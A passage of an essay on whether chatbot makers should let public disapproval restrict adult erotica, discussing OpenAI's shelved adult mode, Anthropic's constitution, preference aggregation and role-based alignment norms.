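Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) summarises the reported reasons for the retreat. Some staff feared that users would form unhealthy attachments and that minors would see sexual content. Investors thought the business gain too small for the risk. The developers also found it hard to train the models on sexual content, because earlier training had taught them to avoid it. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Thubron adds in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company was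 dropping side projects to concentrate on products for businesses.

In early September 2026, ChatGPT's adult content option still had no launch date and the restrictions on erotic content remained in force, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026). OpenAI had meanwhile launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with tighter limits on explicit content for users it identifies as 13 to 17, according to *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). On 7 October, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reported that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had found that the teen version's guardrails weren't working as promised.

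People gave several kinds of reason for stopping the adult mode, and different evidence would answer each of them.

| Reason to refuse Elena | How it came up at OpenAI | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to users | Staff feared unhealthy attachment | Studies of adults who use such a service |
| Protecting minors | Staff feared that children would see the content | Tests of how often age checks fail |
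| The company's own interests | Investors saw more risk than profit | Sales, legal advice, other priorities |
| Public disapproval | Not an official reason, but critics objected | Nothing about the effects, if the objection is to erotica itself |

The right to moral independence would allow a government to act on the first two reasons if the evidence were good enough. The test results for the teenage version strengthen the worry about minors, since a company that struggles to restrict content for users it has identified as teenagers may also struggle to keep them out of an adult mode. But this worry is a reason to fix the age checks, and it would no longer apply if they worked.

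The company's own interests are harder to classify, because they can depend on other people's disapproval. Investors may fear lawsuits over real injuries, or protests from people who find erotica disgusting. In *Palmore v. Sidoti*, the judges refused to let the law give effect to private prejudice even indirectly. A private company has more freedom than a court. A bookshop, for example, needn't stock erotica. Elena can also try a competitor, but her complaint would be much stronger if the few companies with capable models all gave in to the same pressure.

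The scandal over the rival chatbot Grok doesn't settle Elena's case either, because her honeymooners are invented. Thubron describes how users had Grok produce sexualised images of real people, some of them children. Those people had an obvious personal objection, so we can condemn what happened to them without counting other people's disapproval.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, calls its equivalent document a constitution and rewrote it in January 2026. It relies more on judgement, and on explaining the reasons behind it, than on a list of content rules. Anthropic asks Claude to consider how likely and serious a harm is, whether the person at risk has consented and how vulnerable they may be, and to weigh this against benefits such as creative work and people's freedom to run their own lives. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of its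 default behaviour within limits. Anthropic forbids sexual material involving children in all cases.

Elena's age and consent would count in her favour under this approach, and signs that a user might be a child would count heavily against. A stranger's distaste isn't a harm to anyone in the conversation. But Anthropic also wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational damage to the company, so here too disapproval can affect the decision indirectly. OpenAI's categories make it easier to predict how a request will be handled, while Anthropic's approach makes it easier to ask whether a refusal has a good reason.

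In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, using Polis, an online platform for large group discussions. The sample was meant to represent American adults by age, gender, income and region. These participants considered general principles, while OpenAI's considered particular answers. Asking about principles makes it easier to separate disapproval of one user's request from a judgement about what everyone should be able to ask for. But people may agree on a principle such as "respect adults' choices" and still disagree about whether it covers Elena's novella.

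### One standard, personal settings or an agreed role

A company could give everybody the same chatbot, trained on one merged standard. This is simple, and outsiders can inspect the standard and complain about it. Merging is also an attractive way to handle disagreement, since the Borda count favours answers that hardly anyone finds unacceptable. Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. That may be fine for a question about tax, but it would be a poor way to choose fiction.

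The company could instead let the chatbot adapt to each user within limits. OpenAI says no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and suggests later work could define several defaults for people with different values. Adapting to each user largely removes the conflict over private requests such as Elena's, as it did for the prude and the lewd man.

Whether the company adapts the chatbot to individuals or to groups affects how much other people's disapproval counts. Suppose Elena lives in a conservative town and the company sets its defaults by region. Her neighbours' disapproval would then determine what she can read, more than it would under a worldwide standard, because a larger share of the people around her object. A setting that she controls avoids this, but somebody still has to set the outer limits for all users and decide whose preferences count in setting them.

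*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes four common assumptions: that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, that rational agents must do so, that serving one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that serving many people means satisfying their combined preferences. In place of the last two, it proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as general assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms.

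The paper argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a ranking records their conclusion but not why they reached it. It also argues that current training methods conflate whether an answer meets a particular norm with whether a rater prefers it all things considered. A rater who dislikes erotica may put Elena's novella last even if he agrees that a good writing assistant would have written it. He could say so if the company asked him about the assistant's role. He would be like the liberal prude in Suzumura's remedy, who hates what the lewd man reads but doesn't want his own wish to count.

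Roles also explain why the same request can deserve different answers. A school's homework tutor should refuse Elena's request even if she is an adult, because that isn't what the tutor is for. A tool for romance writers should probably accept it. Neither answer depends on how many people approve of erotica. The paper favours many AI systems with different norms over one system that serves the merged preferences of humanity.

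The weak point is deciding who takes part in the negotiation. Elena, the company, and parents who worry about age checks all have a stake in the outcome. But if a man counts as affected merely because he hates the idea of her reading the novella, he joins the negotiation too and perhaps gets a veto. Requiring reasons that the other parties could accept could prevent this. Parents who ask for working age checks can offer such a reason. The man can say that he finds erotica degrading, but Elena has no reason to accept his opinion as a rule for what she reads in her own time. This requirement excludes many of the same preferences as Dworkin's filter, so people who reject the filter will probably reject the requirement too.

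*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises both preference rankings and plain-text rules, such as the Model Spec, as ways to write down norms. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Edelman and colleagues think that separating people's real values from habits, social pressure and addiction requires a standard that preferences don't supply. Plain text can state values, but people have to revise it whenever a vague principle fails in a new situation, and it can end up including slogans. Edelman and colleagues want "thick" models of value, which would represent what a person cares about and why. Such a model might distinguish a parent's fear for a child from contempt for people who read erotica. They admit that most of this work is still theoretical.

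### The case for counting disapproval

Some people who object to Elena's novella have better arguments than disgust. They may say that private habits affect other people. Partners have a complaint if chatbot romances lead users to neglect them, and so do people who appear in stories without their consent. These complaints express personal preferences, which any of the proposals above can count. They support limits that match the harm, such as a ban on explicit stories about real people. Claims of harm need evidence, so OpenAI's plan to study attachment was reasonable. A study that found no harm ought to change these objectors' minds, and if it doesn't, they probably had another reason.

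A subtler argument is that chatbot erotica could affect the culture everyone shares. One novella for one reader won't, but if a chatbot writes erotica for millions of people every week, everyone has to live with whatever that does to expectations about sex and love, regardless of their own chatbot settings. However, Dworkin accepted limits only on the public display of pornography, and a private chat is more like a book read at home.

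The argument does have some force for defaults, which OpenAI observes are powerful because many users never change them. What a chatbot offers unprompted is also the closest it comes to a public display. It therefore seems fair to keep erotica off until an adult turns it on, even if some of the people who want this have mixed motives, because Elena can change the setting in a minute, whereas a ban would stop her from getting her story at all. Anyone worried about culture should also worry about a merged standard, which could give millions of readers the same inoffensive prose.

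The most serious argument for counting other people's disapproval is democratic. A few companies now decide what a widely used technology will write, and their executives answer to investors. Altman's remark about the moral police raises the question of who elected the people who make these rules. If the public has a right to help decide, it seems high-handed to tell people that their moral convictions don't count.

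Some decisions about chatbots have to apply to everyone. People must agree on how strictly to check ages, since stricter checks keep out more children but turn away more adults and collect more private data. They must also agree on how much evidence of harm justifies a restriction, and on who inspects the companies. Counting opinions seems as fair here as it did for taxes or for choosing between rules for allocating kidneys. But people don't have to agree on whether Elena reads her novella, because a chatbot can write it for her without writing it for her neighbour.

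Company surveys are only weakly democratic. OpenAI chose the participants, the requests and the possible answers, and then decided which conclusions to accept. Voters can remove a legislature that bans erotica, and in many countries a court can overrule it, but survey participants have no way to remove or overrule the company.

Elena's defenders would also be unwise to rely on OpenAI's participants having been more permissive than the company, because another thousand people, in other countries, might have voted the other way. If counting the people who disapprove of erotica is a bad way to decide whether she gets the story, so is counting the people who don't mind it. A better reason to let her have it is that she is an adult who wants to read something that hurts nobody, and this reason would hold even if nobody else wanted the story.
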